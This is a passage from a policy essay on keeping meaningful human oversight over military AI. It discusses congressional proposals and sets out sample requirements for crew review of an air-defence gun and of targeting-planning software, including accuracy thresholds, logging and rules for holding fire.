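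People also need the expertise to exercise whatever oversight remains. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, warns that oversight may become a formality if operators defer to AI and lose the ability to evaluate it. This is a good reason to keep analysts practising without the software.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes an effort in Congress to put decision-support systems under formal control, after the armed forces used many of them to plan strikes in Iran. That would help close the gap that leaves the planning cell's software outside Directive 3000.09. Another bill, described in The Debrief, would confine autonomous weapons to areas, target sets and periods that people define in advance. A weapon that couldn't complete an engagement within those limits would have to break it off until an operator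 and a commander had reviewed it. The commander's sector and time limits for the gun already work much like this.

### Sample requirements

The percentages and times below are placeholders, and someone with authority over the system has to set the actual values. The clauses assume that the legal review and the operators' training are already in place.

For the air-defence gun:

During an alert, the screen must show the gun's mode, the object's position, one or two facts the crew can check, the latest moment to stop the shot, and any failed sensor or untested condition. With eight seconds per object, crews must stop at least 90% of wrong engagements and allow at least 85% of right ones in every condition approved for use. Doing nothing counts as allowing the shot. Testers must use at least 46 wrong classifications in each condition, of which crews may miss no more than one. The gun must log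 its sensor data, classifications, screen contents and the crew's actions on one clock. If crews cannot meet the 90% and 85% requirements in some condition, the gun must not fire in that condition. The only exception is a sector and period that the commander has confirmed, before activation, to be free of friendly and civilian aircraft.

For the planning cell's software:

> For each nomination, the software shall automatically show the sources and the dates of their observations, any conflicts, known assumptions, the most likely civilian use, and what would change the recommendation. The analyst shall record a view of the building before seeing the software's label, and shall check at least one item outside the software. With 50 minutes per building, cells shall reject or send back at least 90% of wrong nominations and accept at least 60% of right ones at the first review. Testers shall measure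 these rates separately with fresh, old and conflicting evidence. The software shall log its version, the sources it used, and who accepted or rejected each nomination and why. A nomination shall lapse if the commander cannot state the building's military use, the expected advantage and the expected civilian harm by the deadline.

For decision support with a deadline of minutes, such as the moving vehicle:

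The software must show the vehicle, the strongest evidence for and against attacking it, and the time left. Nobody may approve the strike unless a source outside the software has confirmed the target and the commander has judged the expected civilian harm at the place of attack. If either the confirmation or the judgment is missing when the time runs out, the vehicle must be allowed to leave.

The fallback differs because a commander can set the gun's sector and period in advance, but a building's use can change by the evening. Approving the building as a target in advance would only hide the lack of an explanation.

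Under these rules, the cell will lose some real targets, and the gun may have to hold fire in fog while drones approach. The commander can reduce these problems by changing the surroundings. For example, if fog is forecast between 02:00 and 05:00, the helicopters can use another route during those hours, which leaves a sector where the gun may fire.
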